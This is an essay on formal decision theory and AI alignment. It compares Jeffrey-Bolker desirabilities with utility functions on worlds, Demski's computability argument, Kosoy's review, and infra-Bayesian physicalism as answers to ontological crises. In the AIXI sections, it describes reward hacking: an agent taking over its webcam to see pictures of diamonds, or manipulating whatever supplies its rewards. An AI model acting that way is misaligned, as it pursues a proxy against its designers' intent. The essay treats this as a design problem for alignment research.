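The desirability of the tautology is 0 in both cases. The change is allowed if every proposition in her algebra has a desirability above −2, which keeps cV + d positive. The two pairs rank every proposition in the same order, even though P and V describe a fan who thinks the match is even and would be as pleased by a win as upset by a defeat, while P′ and V′ describe one who is confident of winning and dreads losing.

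A bet may not tell the two fans apart. Suppose we ask each fan whether she would rather have a prize if her team wins or the same prize if it loses. If the prize adds 0.2 to the first fan's desirability in either case, she finds the two bets equally good. The same formulas then make the prize worth about 0.08 to the confident fan after a win and 0.67 after a defeat. We might expect her to prefer the first bet, but she also finds them equally good, because she thinks a defeat is less likely but would value the prize much more after one. Savage excludes this possibility by requiring the value of an outcome to be the same in every state. Broome, following Bolker and Jeffrey, explains that other theories obtain unique probabilities by starting from a larger set of preferences, including preferences about gambles that may be causally impossible.

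Some probabilities are the same in every representation. If A is exactly as good as the tautology, then cV(A) + d = 1 and P′(A) = P(A). For other propositions, preferences alone may not determine whether an agent has a strong belief and a weak desire or the reverse. If its preferences change along with its ontology, they also may not determine how much of the change is in its values and how much is in its beliefs.

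One way to restore uniqueness is to assume that V has no upper or lower limit. Then cV + d is negative for some sufficiently bad proposition if c is positive, and for some sufficiently good one if c is negative, so c must be 0. V has to be unlimited in both directions because, as Broome notes, a function unlimited in only one direction can always be turned into a bounded one.

Broome and Joyce disagree about whether a rational agent can have unbounded desirabilities. The usual objection to them is the St Petersburg paradox, a gamble with prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, and probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the expected utility is infinite. Joyce considers this a compelling reason to reject unbounded preferences. Broome replies that constructing the gamble requires attaching probabilities to prizes at will, which Jeffrey's theory does not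 allow. If the agent's own probabilities for the prizes were 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, the prizes would add only 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 to the expected utility.

Joyce's own solution is to add a second ranking, of propositions by how confident the agent is in them, instead of trying to derive beliefs from preferences. Joyce notes that a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events more likely than others. An agent with bounded preferences can even satisfy all of Bolker's conditions while holding incoherent beliefs, such as that X is more likely than Y and that not-X is more likely than not-Y. The confidence ranking has its own axioms. One is that if Z excludes both X and Y, the agent is at least as confident in X as in Y exactly when it is at least as confident in "X or Z" as in "Y or Z". Two further conditions connect this ranking to the agent's preferences. Joyce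 proves that together they determine a single P, and determine V up to the choice of zero and unit. London and Mohseni mention a third way to restore uniqueness, which uses only judgements that two propositions are equally likely.

### News and acts

Schwarz's *A note on the scaling of desirability* uses Jeffrey's other name for desirability, "news value". Philosophers disagree about whether the value of an act is its value as news.

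Broome illustrates the dispute with a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think alike. If both act nicely, each gets 5, and if both act nastily, each gets 1. If only one acts nastily, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose you are 90% confident that your twin will do the same as you, whatever you do. The desirability of "I act nicely" is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and that of "I act nastily" is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice has no effect on your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you get more by acting nastily. Causal decision theorists conclude that you should act nastily, and that Jeffrey's theory confuses evidence for a good result with a cause of one.

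Broome accepts that this may be a good objection to the theory as a guide to decisions, but not as a theory of value. Acting nicely would be better for you in the sense that you would be right to be pleased to learn that you were going to do it. Joyce, a causal decision theorist, rejects Jeffrey's rule for choosing acts but keeps its underlying theory of desirability. Joyce's version evaluates an act with the probabilities you would have if you supposed that you caused it to be true, instead of those you would have if you learned that it was true. The formula is otherwise the same, and Joyce concludes that "all value is news value viewed from some epistemic perspective". Both versions can attach desirabilities to propositions, although they use different probabilities as weights.

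## The argument against utility functions on worlds, and the replies

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory works without states, but that alone is no reason to give up a utility function on states. Demski tries to give one in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. Much of the argument concerns what a computer program can calculate rather than what happens when an agent changes its ontology.

### Reductive utility

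Demski opposes reductive utility, the view that worlds are physical configurations of the universe, that utility is a function of worlds, and that this function is computable.

The first tenet assumes that there is some basic stuff, such as quarks or strings, and basic statements about it, such as where each particle is. These statements are logically independent of one another, and a world determines whether each is true. The second tenet rules out moral facts beyond the facts about the world, so an agent that knew everything about a world could not be uncertain about how good it was.

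U is computable if a program can calculate the utility of any world as precisely as we like. We describe the world by an infinite string of 0s and 1s, with one digit for each basic statement. The program gets this string and a margin of error, ε, and must halt and print a number within ε of the world's utility.

Demski had only heard people defend this view in conversation, and admitted that it may be a straw man. The main argument for computability is that an agent has to use U to make decisions, so it must be able to calculate U. One commenter objected that a general can often tell that a manoeuvre improves the chances of victory without calculating them. Demski agreed that the argument is weak but thought it had some merit. The Go program AlphaGo learns rough values for unfinished positions, but it does so using feedback from finished games, which it can score exactly.

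### A button that no program can evaluate

Suppose an agent can press a button on any day it likes. The utility is 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. We can write each history as a string such as 0001000…, where the 1 marks the day of the press. The string with only zeros is the history in which the agent never presses.

The obvious program for calculating U looks for a 1 and prints 10 when it finds one, so it searches forever on the string of zeros. No other program works either. Suppose one did, and we ran it on the string of zeros with ε = 1. It would have to halt and print a number between −11 and −9 after reading only finitely many digits, say none after the thousandth. If we then ran it on the string whose only 1 is in place 1,001, it would read the same digits and print the same number, but the right answer is 10.

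A computable utility function must therefore be continuous, which here means that digits far enough along the string affect the utility as little as we like. If pressing on day t were worth 10/2ᵗ and never pressing were worth 0, U would be computable. A program that found no 1 in the first ten places could print 0 and be wrong by less than 0.005.

Another commenter thought the problem came from a badly chosen description and suggested using just two worlds, "pressed" and "never pressed". Demski replied that the agent can't observe which of these is true, only whether it has pressed the button so far. We could add a digit to the front of the string that is 1 if the agent ever presses the button, and a program could then calculate U by reading that digit. But the string 1000… would then describe an impossible history, in which the agent presses the button but not on any day. Demski challenged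 the critics to find a description that covers every history, makes U computable and has no impossible strings.

Nobody can meet this challenge if programs must also be able to work out from the description whether the agent pressed on a given day. A program could then check whether the agent ever presses and, if so, search for the day, so it would halt on every string. But a program that halts on every infinite string of 0s and 1s reads at most some fixed number of digits, so it can give only finitely many different answers. This would mean there is a last day on which the agent could press the button, but there is no such day.

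Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, finds discontinuous utility functions strange and poorly motivated, partly because they may leave an agent with no best policy. Suppose that pressing the button on day t is worth 10 − 1/t, and never pressing it is still worth −10. Waiting one more day is always a little better, but waiting forever is the worst thing the agent can do. An agent with no best policy might settle for a limit on how much it loses. Demski wants to cover every coherent pattern of preference, so as not to exclude any that humans have, and some people may well have discontinuous preferences. For example, anyone who thinks that no finite future for humanity, however long, is almost as good as an endless one has a discontinuous utility function.

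### Updating without evaluating worlds

To decide whether to press the button, the agent needs only the desirabilities of "I press today" and "I do not press today", not the utility of any complete history. In Demski's example, the agent starts with a credence of 1/2 that it will never press the button and divides the other 1/2 among the days, with a credence of 1/2ᵗ⁺¹ that it will press on day t.

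If the agent has not pressed after n days, its credence that it will ever do so is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), and its expected utility is 20/(2ⁿ + 1) − 10:

| Days without a press | Credence that it will ever press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

Each row can be calculated in a few steps of arithmetic, even though no program can calculate U. On the first day, "I press today" has a desirability of 10 and "I do not press today" has a desirability of −3.33, so the agent presses at once. The example comes from the procrastination paradox, a puzzle about agents that keep putting off a task because each trusts its successor to do it. Demski does not claim to solve it.

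This calculation does not depend on Jeffrey and Bolker's theory. U is a well-defined function on infinite strings, and the last column lists its expected values. Demski notes in passing that one could also use standard probability theory and require only the expected values to be computable. So the example is an argument against the computability tenet, and someone who accepts the argument can still believe in physical worlds and a utility function on them.

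Demski's preferred version of the theory uses logical induction, a method published by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016 for assigning probabilities to statements, including mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains the idea behind it in terms of Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent with incoherent credences would accept but that is certain to lose it money. The usual standard of rationality rules out all Dutch books, even those that only a bookmaker who knew every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs could find, while logical induction rules out only those that are easy to find. We can picture it as a market in which simple programs trade shares in statements, and the price of a share is the agent's credence. Demski adds shares whose price is the agent's expected utility, so the agent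 has expectations of utility without having a utility function. These shares may pay out as rewards arrive. If they never do, they still have a market price, as collector's items do, and trading still makes the prices more coherent over time.

These agents can still handle the button problem badly. If there is a real benefit to waiting, an agent might wait forever while always assigning a substantial probability to stopping some day. Demski calls this belief perfectly coherent, just as it is logically consistent to believe in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number. But the people who built such a system might object strongly to its behaviour, and Demski counts this as an alignment problem.

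### Kosoy's review

In a long review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy agrees with Demski that the problem of ontology is real, and that it seems more natural to state preferences in terms of things like human welfare than quantum fields. But Kosoy thinks Jeffrey and Bolker's theory is at best a hint of a solution. A complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent constructs its propositions and explain how observations change the desirabilities of those propositions. It would also need theorems showing that the resulting theory gives an agent real guidance.

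The point about language matters a great deal for the agent that wants a region to be at 20 degrees. "The region is at 20 degrees" might be a basic sentence of the agent's language, or it might abbreviate a long sentence about the motion of atoms. If it is an abbreviation, the agent can no longer use it once its ontology no longer includes atoms. Bolker's four conditions can hold in either case.

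The point about updating is less damaging, because updating has a standard rule. If an agent becomes certain of E and nothing else changes, the new desirability of A is the old desirability of "A and E". The table above follows this rule, where E is "I have not pressed so far". However, E must already be in the agent's algebra, so the rule doesn't apply when the agent discovers a kind of thing it had never thought of.

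Kosoy suspects that Demski expects logical induction to fill these gaps, but thinks Demski has not shown that it can. As Demski and colleagues explain, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many propositions at any time, and the list grows as it runs. This is promising because it resembles an agent acquiring new propositions, but they all come from a formal language that is fixed at the start. A new physics would have to be expressible in that language from the beginning, and the growth of the list doesn't identify which of the new sentences is about temperature.

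Kosoy concludes that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory is not enough to solve the ontology problem. Kosoy also considers it unnecessary, because a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism handles changes of ontology while keeping a utility function, although it restricts which utility functions an agent can have. If that theory works, giving up utility functions is at most one of several ways to deal with an ontological crisis.

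### When the expectation is uncomputable too

Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Researchers do not yet fully understand the computable ones, and Kosoy would rather they understood this simpler case before generalising. Kosoy further questions how often an agent that can't calculate U will be able to calculate all the expected values it needs.

Kosoy changes Demski's example so that it can't. In the new version, the agent believes that its behaviour depends on a computer program, which someone generated at the beginning of time by tossing a coin for each digit. The agent will press the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps, and will never press it if the program never halts. The utilities are the same as before.

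The agent can calculate its credence that it will press on any given day. For day 5, it only has to run the finitely many programs that could halt within five steps. But its credence that it will ever press is the probability that a random program halts. This is Chaitin's constant, which no program can calculate to any desired precision.

To see why, suppose an agent knew the constant to within a very small margin. It could run all programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that had halted, until the total was less than 1/2ⁿ below the constant. A program of n digits has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. Any program of n digits or fewer that was still running could never halt, because halting would push the total above the constant. The agent would then know which programs of up to n digits halt, for any n, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out in general.

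The expected utility is 20 times Chaitin's constant minus 10, so it is uncomputable as well. It remains uncomputable if the agent waits a few days, because the new credence differs from the old one only by amounts that the agent can calculate. The agent can still decide to press today, since that is worth 10 and nothing is worth more. But suppose someone offered it a fixed payment to give up control of the button. The agent could keep raising its lower bound on the button's value by running programs for longer. If the payment were worth more than the button, the agent might never find out.

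The agent in Demski's example can compute its expectations but not U, while the agent in Kosoy's can compute neither. Whether the move from worlds to propositions helps therefore depends on the agent's credences. Demski's more modest claim, that some agents can compute the desirabilities of their propositions but not a utility function on worlds, still holds because it needs only one example.

In the discussion of the essay, Demski traced the difficulty to countable additivity, which requires the probability that the agent ever presses the button to equal the sum of the probabilities for day 1, day 2 and so on. An agent can't enforce a rule about infinitely many propositions by checking finitely many of them. Demski considered it an advantage that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory does not include this rule.

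Bolker's version of the theory does include countable additivity, though, because it follows from the continuity condition. In the sequence of propositions "I press by day 1, or never", "I press by day 2, or never" and so on, each follows from the one before, and at least one is true whatever happens. By continuity, their desirabilities must approach that of the tautology. This happens only if the probabilities of pressing on each separate day add up to the probability that the agent ever presses.

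If an agent gives up continuity, its credence that it will ever press the button can be higher than the sum of its credences for the separate days, although not lower. In Kosoy's example, it could choose any convenient number between Chaitin's constant and 1, and its expected utility would then be easy to calculate on every later day. Logical induction allows something like this, since the coherence conditions that Demski and colleagues list for it cover only finite sums. But part of the agent's confidence that it will press the button then doesn't belong to any particular day, which makes it very like the agent that always expects to stop procrastinating and never does.

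### What the argument contributes on ontology

In reply to a commenter who defended utility functions, Demski agreed that *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* was not much of a case against them. The essay argued only that there is an alternative, plausibly a more useful one, to one specific view that includes them. A later comment on the essay separates three points that it had combined: we can define credences directly on propositions, we can define utilities directly on propositions, and if we do, it is less odd that the corresponding function on worlds might be uncomputable. Demski writes that presenting all this as a choice between two complete packages was "a false dichotomy for illustration".

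Computability and ontological crises are independent problems. The agent with the button has the same propositions every day and only learns which of them are true, so its ontology never changes. De Blanc's agent in the corridor has the utility function (0, 0, 0, 1), which a simple program can calculate, but it still has an ontological crisis when it discovers a fifth cell.

Demski's claim that worlds may never be complete is the part of the argument that bears on ontology. Several commenters pointed out that a utility function need not be about quarks, since its "worlds" can be the states of whatever model the agent uses. Demski replied that an agent can always add another fact to such a state, even one that has no effect on anything else. For example, people added atoms and quarks to their picture of the world without necessarily changing the rest of it. Savage's small worlds allow for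 this only with an account of how to extend a small world that turns out to be too coarse, and of how different small worlds fit together. Demski thinks such an account would look very much like Jeffrey and Bolker's theory.

This is a good answer for the chess program that learns that tables have colours, because the program keeps all its old propositions. It does not cover an agent that has to give some of them up. Demski also accepts that if an agent's descriptions are sometimes complete and sometimes not, that counts against Bolker's atomless algebra as well as against utility functions on worlds.

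Kosoy's own proposal is to define the utility function on a macroscopic description of the world. If an agent cares about people, its utility function includes a model of what a person is. When the agent later learns physics, it gains a more detailed model of how people and other large things behave, but it never has to restate its goal in terms of quarks.

Demski doubts that human values fit into any single macroscopic ontology. In one caricature of classical economics, only individuals have utility, and each values only their own pleasure. In what Demski calls the hippie ontology, people and things have good or bad energy, and people can be on the same wavelength. Someone who sees merit in both can't average them, because they are largely about different things. Demski thinks this person has philosophical work to do, which may never produce a fixed set of entities on which to define a utility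 function. Kosoy replies that a theory of ideal agents does not have to reconcile these two ontologies. Humans are only partly coherent, their preferences change over time, and an AI would have to learn how they change by studying humans, because no principle of rationality determines it.

They disagree about whether the change is a kind of reasoning or just a fact about human psychology, but neither expects to derive the new values from the old ones with axioms like Bolker's. The strong version of the artifact claim needs a guarantee of that kind to eliminate the problem entirely.

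Demski still uses utility functions. *Understanding Trust*, which is about when an agent would not want to modify itself, defines the agent's utility as a random variable, which is a function on a set of possibilities. But its theorems use only the expected value of this variable given propositions such as "I respond to this observation with this action". A reader could replace these expected values with desirabilities without changing the proofs. The sets of observations and actions stay fixed either way.

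## Utility functions that survive a change of ontology

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory has no utility function on states, so a change of model can't leave one undefined. At least three other designs keep the utility function but define it on something the agent never replaces, so it stays defined however much the agent's model of physics changes. The formal error therefore comes from tying utility to one replaceable model, not from using a utility function at all. Each of these designs has a drawback, though, which mostly concerns what the agent's goal ends up being about.

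### Percepts

AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step it receives a percept, made up of sensory data and a reward. Its hypotheses are computer programs that predict its percepts from its actions, and it tries to maximise its reward. De Blanc points out that this design avoids ontological crises, because the set of possible percept sequences is one part of the agent's ontology that does not change.

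We can redesign the agent in the corridor in the same way. Its percepts are "left end", "right end" and "neither". It will make ten moves, and its utility is the number of times it sees the right end. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of ten percepts, and each has a utility. If the agent starts at the left end, believes the corridor has four cells and plans to keep moving right, it expects to arrive on the third move and get a utility of 8. If it then learns that the corridor has five cells, it expects a utility of 7 instead. Its predictions have changed, but it needs no map from new cells to old ones.

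However, the agent now wants to see the right end, and a picture of it in front of the camera would be just as good as standing there. *Ontology identification*, an essay on how to give an AI the goal of making diamonds, describes the same problem with AIXI. If AIXI's goal is to see pictures of diamonds, it can build a machine that takes over its webcam and shows it those pictures. De Blanc finds rewards unsatisfactory for this reason, since they are only a proxy for the changes that designers want in the world, and the agent may manipulate whatever supplies them. An agent that values only what it perceives also can't care about the lamp in the sealed box, because the lamp doesn't affect its percepts.

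There is no general rule for finding diamonds inside AIXI's hypotheses, so we can't make it care about diamonds themselves by looking for them there. The hypotheses are arbitrary programs. We know what their outputs mean, because the outputs are predictions of the webcam's data, but we don't know how to interpret their internal workings in general. The best predictor might even simulate a universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves, and then induce that civilisation to predict the data. A formula for counting diamonds would then have to find the civilisation, decode its thoughts and locate its concept of a diamond.

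A utility function defined on percepts also depends on the sensors staying the same. If engineers give the corridor agent a camera that produces different data, its utility function is undefined again.

### One ontology for every hypothesis

Designers who want the goal to be about the world can choose a single ontology, define utility on its states, and give the agent a prior that covers only hypotheses stated in that ontology. Unlike de Blanc's agent, which switches from one ontology to another, this agent can never abandon its ontology, because it has no hypotheses outside it. Evidence only shifts its credence among states that already have utilities. If the ontology is expressive enough, the agent will model any new findings within it. If not, none of its hypotheses will fit and the agent will become more and more confused. In both cases the utility function still applies, but it may no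 longer correspond to reality in the way the designers intended.

*Ontology identification* illustrates this with AIXI-atomic, a variant of AIXI in which every hypothesis describes a universe made of classical atoms. Its goal is to maximise the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. This number is easy to calculate because every hypothesis lists the atoms and their bonds. The agent then receives data from quantum experiments. Classical atoms do not follow quantum physics, so the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's webcam.

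On this hypothesis, what we call diamonds are only part of the simulation. AIXI-atomic will try to maximise the number of diamonds in the universe that contains the computer, and its behaviour in ours is hard to predict. Although its ontology was expressive enough to model the data, its goal no longer refers to the things its designers cared about.

The agent behaves exactly like one that believes in quarks but is indifferent to everything made of them. Suppose such an agent is 99% confident that the universe consists of quarks, and gives every such universe a utility of 0. Those universes contribute nothing to the expected utility of any action, so the agent's choices depend only on the possibilities in the remaining 1%. By the usual definition, neither agent is in an ontological crisis, since both have a well-defined goal and can plan. This may be worse for the designers than an agent that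 stops working.

A better choice of ontology might help. *Ontology identification* considers dynamic Bayesian networks, which model the world as variables that influence one another from one moment to the next. These networks can represent any program with limited memory. Because the networks represent causes, a goal could refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But the same failure could return if the most natural network for the data simulates some other program. The agent also can't always ask its programmers what they meant. If it defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms and finds only quantum fields, it will not know where to look for them.

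### Facts about programs

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) keeps utility functions but makes utility depend on what computer programs output and on which of those programs the physical world runs. Each physical hypothesis can have its own set of states, such as arrangements of atoms or quantum fields, because the utility function does not refer to those states.

Kosoy and Appel first consider giving every hypothesis a map from its physical states to the ontology of the agent's values, much like de Blanc's φ. They object that such a map makes absurd hypotheses too simple. Suppose the agent gives more credence to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. If a description already explains how to find paperclips among quantum fields, adding that a constant of nature doubles when all the paperclips are red makes it only slightly longer. Without the map, the addition would have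 to define a paperclip in terms of quantum fields, so the hypothesis would be long and therefore improbable.

They propose instead that value belongs to the computations that physical processes carry out. If an agent cares only about its own experiences, the relevant program is its own source code, and the inputs are its possible histories. If it wants diamonds, the relevant programs simulate the physics in which its designers defined "diamond".

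We fix a finite list of programs. Let y be an assignment of an output to every program on the list. Only one assignment is correct, but the agent can't run all the programs, so it doesn't know which. Let α be the set of assignments that are consistent with the physical world. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) illustrates α with the calculation 7 × 9. If every assignment in α gives 63, the world runs this calculation somewhere. If some give 16 and others 42, nothing in the world depends on the answer, so nobody in that world has ever typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

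The theory uses a loss function, L(y, α), which is a utility function turned upside down, so lower numbers are better. The correct assignment is always consistent with the world, so y must belong to α. For a single program that outputs 0 or 1, this leaves four cases:

| | y | α |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs and outputs 0 | 0 | {0} |
| The program runs and outputs 1 | 1 | {1} |
| The program does not run but would output 0 | 0 | {0, 1} |
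| The program does not run but would output 1 | 1 | {0, 1} |

The loss function assigns a number to each row. A new theory of physics may change the agent's beliefs about which row is true, but the rows stay the same.

### From physics to programs

A procedure called the bridge transform derives beliefs about these rows from a physical hypothesis. The hypothesis determines which combinations of program outputs and physical states are possible. To find out whether a program is running, we change its output and hold the physical state fixed. If the new combination is impossible, the physical state depends on the output, so the program must be running. Otherwise, it may not be running.

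For example, suppose the physical world is a screen that is either dark or lit. On one hypothesis, the screen is dark if the program outputs 0 and lit if it outputs 1. A dark screen with an output of 1 is then impossible, so the program is running. On another hypothesis, the screen is dark whatever the program outputs. A dark screen is then possible with either output, and the program may not be running.

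Hypotheses can also involve chance. If the screen lights up with probability 0.9 when the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 when it is 0, the two distributions overlap by 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the highest probability the agent can assign to the program not running.

The agent applies the bridge transform to each of its hypotheses separately, discards the physical states, and averages the results, weighted by its credence in each hypothesis. A classical hypothesis and a quantum one may share no states, but both lead to beliefs about the same programs, and the same loss function applies to both.

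The procedure doesn't work if the agent has a single probability distribution. Changing an output then shifts probability from one combination to another, so the result is no longer the agent's distribution, and almost every program counts as running. The theory therefore uses infra-Bayesian beliefs, which are sets of distributions. The agent does not consider any distribution in the set more likely to be right than another, and it chooses the action whose worst-case expected loss is lowest. So the agent keeps its utility function but no longer maximises expected utility in the usual sense.

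*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* addresses ontology identification by treating facts about programs as the correct ontology and providing methods for translating goals into it. Physical states aren't meant to help with this problem, according to a reply to a reader's question in the discussion of the theory. The approach is a special case of using one ontology for every hypothesis, and designers still have to translate the goal.

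Kosoy and Appel work out the translation for cellular automata, which are grids of cells where a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from the states of nearby cells. Part of a grid's history counts as real if the world runs the programs that calculate it. Each real part is assigned the loss it would have if everything it leaves open were filled in as badly as possible, and the overall loss is the lowest of these. They expect the same method to work for diamonds, because a theory of physics is mathematically similar to a cellular automaton. They leave theories that involve chance as an open problem.

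The agent that wants a region to be at 20 degrees would then have a loss function about programs that simulate a classical gas. When it adopted quantum physics, it would check whether the quantum world runs those programs, whereas AIXI-atomic looks for a classical world that runs quantum physics. This keeps the physicalist agent's goal closer to our world, but two difficulties remain. A quantum gas does not follow the exact paths of a classical one, so the designers would have to choose programs that a real gas runs. If it ran none of them, the loss would still be defined, but the agent would gain nothing by heating the region. And a computer that simulated a gas at 20 degrees would run the same programs as the gas, so the agent could build the computer and leave the region cold. Ogren holds that it does not matter in itself whether a computation takes place in a brain or in a supercomputer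 under Siberia, but this view is more appealing for minds than for the temperature of a region.

### What the monotonicity principle forbids

The bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it is not. Kosoy and Appel defend this by arguing that a closer look at the world could always reveal small details that depend on the program. The agent must therefore always assume that more programs may be running than it knows of, and it prepares for the worst case.

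This restricts what it can want. In an example from the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an agent cares only about the experiences of seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Suppose its designers want it to like red rooms and to consider green rooms worse than no experience at all:

| | Neither room | Red only | Green only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended loss | 5 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
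| Effective loss | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

The effective loss of a case is the highest intended loss among that case and all cases with more experiences. If the agent believes that it sees neither room, it must still allow that it might see the green one, which has a loss of 9. Kosoy and Appel prove that an agent with the intended losses evaluates its options exactly as if it had the effective ones. They therefore require from the start that running more programs never increases the loss, which is called the monotonicity principle.

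It follows that no outcome can be worse than the destruction of everything, however bad the world is. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, and extra copies of itself can never make things worse. The principle also excludes many goals that aim to prevent something, such as a certain kind of suffering.

People do seem to have preferences like these. Kosoy and Appel think the most plausible explanation is that humans are not perfect physicalists, but they also consider that the theory may be wrong or that we should perhaps accept its consequences. They argue that an AI which adopted a user's goals in this distorted form would usually still serve the user well. It would go wrong if it had to choose between total destruction and something even worse, but something else would probably have gone badly wrong before then. This argument is less reassuring for a theory of rational preference,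 which should cover that choice too. A year later, Kosoy still called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

Ogren presents a way to remove the restriction, using mathematics by Kosoy. A new "conservative" version of the bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which as few programs run as the hypothesis allows. The agent can then be certain that a program is not running, and its loss function no longer has to be monotonic.

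The drawback of the conservative transform is that learning more can overturn the agent's conclusions. Suppose the agent's physics has only one state, and the agent doesn't know whether a program outputs 0 or 1. The conservative transform implies that the program is definitely not running. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program definitely is running, although nothing physical has changed. With the original transform, the agent would have considered both possible at first, and learning the output would only have ruled one out.

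A change of ontology can have the same effect. Suppose the agent moves from the physics with one state to a more detailed one that includes the screen, which displays the program's output. The original transform again rules out a possibility, but the result of the conservative one changes from the program definitely not running to it definitely running. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar way to avoid monotonicity in 2021 and expected it to interfere with the agent's ability to learn.

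It is still unknown how well physicalist agents can learn. Ogren considers this the biggest gap in the theory, because nobody has proved limits on how much such an agent loses while it learns about its world. The work on quantum mechanics is also unfinished. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the original theory to quantum mechanics, but several of its proofs depend on the monotonicity principle, and Ogren leaves quantum mechanics without that principle to future research.

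## Whether states and a utility function can be rebuilt from propositions

We can calculate desirabilities for propositions from a utility function on states. Under fairly weak conditions we can also do the reverse, so the two formalisms differ less than the debate between their supporters suggests.

### Finite algebras

Suppose an agent has a set of states, a credence function P and a utility function U. A proposition is then a set of states, and its desirability is the expected utility given that the proposition is true:

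V(A) = Σ U(s) × P(s) / P(A),

where the sum runs over the states s in which A is true. With infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum. These desirabilities meet Bolker's four conditions, provided that we leave out every proposition with probability zero.

To go the other way, we need something to serve as a state. In a finite algebra we can use the atoms, because each atom settles whether every other proposition is true. The hiker's algebra of tomorrow's weather has three atoms: "sunny", "cloudy but dry" and "rain". If we treat these as states, their utilities are their desirabilities, 10, 0 and −5. The desirabilities of the other four possible propositions follow from these and the probabilities, as 6.25 did for "it stays dry". Given the probabilities, a utility function on the three states therefore contains the same information as a list of all seven desirabilities. In *New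 Boundary Lines*, Pérez Carballo (2020) says the atoms of an agent's algebra play the role of possible worlds for that agent, and compares them to Savage's small worlds.

### Stone's theorem

An atomless algebra has no most specific propositions. Suppose someone will toss a coin forever, and each of the agent's propositions is about a finite number of tosses. No proposition in the algebra describes the whole sequence, but an infinite set of them can: "the first toss is heads", "the second toss is tails", and so on.

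The mathematician Marshall Stone proved in 1936 that sets of this kind can serve as states for any algebra. They are called ultrafilters. An ultrafilter is a set of propositions such that

- it does not contain the impossible proposition;
- it contains "A and B" exactly when it contains both A and B;
- for every proposition A, it contains either A or not-A.

*Stone Duality for Boolean Algebras* (Tressl, 2023) explains that each ultrafilter corresponds to a way of labelling every proposition true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not". Each ultrafilter is therefore a complete, consistent description of the world in the agent's own terms. In a finite algebra, an ultrafilter consists of an atom and everything that follows from it. For the hiker, the ultrafilter for a sunny day contains "sunny", "sunny or cloudy", "sunny or rain" and the tautology. The coin algebra has one ultrafilter for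 each infinite sequence of heads and tails.

Let S(A) be the set of ultrafilters that contain A. Then S(A and B) is the overlap of S(A) and S(B), and S(not-A) contains all the ultrafilters not in S(A). By Stone's theorem, different propositions have different sets. Every algebra therefore has the same structure as some algebra of sets of states, even if it was defined without them.

The hard part is to show that there are enough ultrafilters, meaning that whenever A does not follow from B, some ultrafilter contains B but not A. When we can list the propositions, as in the coin algebra, we can build this ultrafilter by starting with B and not-A and going through the list, adding each proposition if it is consistent with what we have so far and its negation if it is not. For algebras too large to list, Tressl's proof uses Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice. This axiom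 allows infinitely many choices without a rule for making them.

States obtained in this way can be impossible to specify. In the algebra of all sets of whole numbers, the sets that contain a given number form an ultrafilter. *Where Do Ultrafilters Come From* (2012) notes that an infinite set such as the whole numbers also has other ultrafilters, but that proving this requires the axiom of choice. For the complete atomless algebras in Bolker's theorem, proving that any state exists requires the axiom of choice, and nobody can write one down.

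Even so, requiring an algebra to be atomless rules out only propositions that are true in exactly one world, not the worlds themselves. Broome introduces Jeffrey's propositions as sets of possible worlds, adding only that the algebra need not contain every such set.

Some of the rebuilt states describe something that could not happen, even though any finite number of propositions in an ultrafilter are consistent with one another. For an agent with a button, one ultrafilter contains "I press the button eventually" and also "I do not press it on day n" for every n. If the agent gives up continuity, the probability of this state is the part of its confidence in eventually pressing the button that it does not assign to any particular day.

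### The utility of a state

An ultrafilter is not a proposition, so it has no desirability of its own. But we can approach it through more and more specific propositions. Suppose the coin is fair and the tosses determine a prize between 0 and 1, written in binary, with heads as the digit 1 and tails as 0. The agent values the prize at face value. Consider the sequence that alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads:

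| What the agent knows | Range of possible prizes | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Heads | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Heads, tails | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Heads, tails, heads | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.6875 |
| Heads, tails, heads, tails | 0.625 to 0.6875 | 0.65625 |

The desirabilities approach 2/3, which is the prize for the whole sequence and the obvious choice for its utility.

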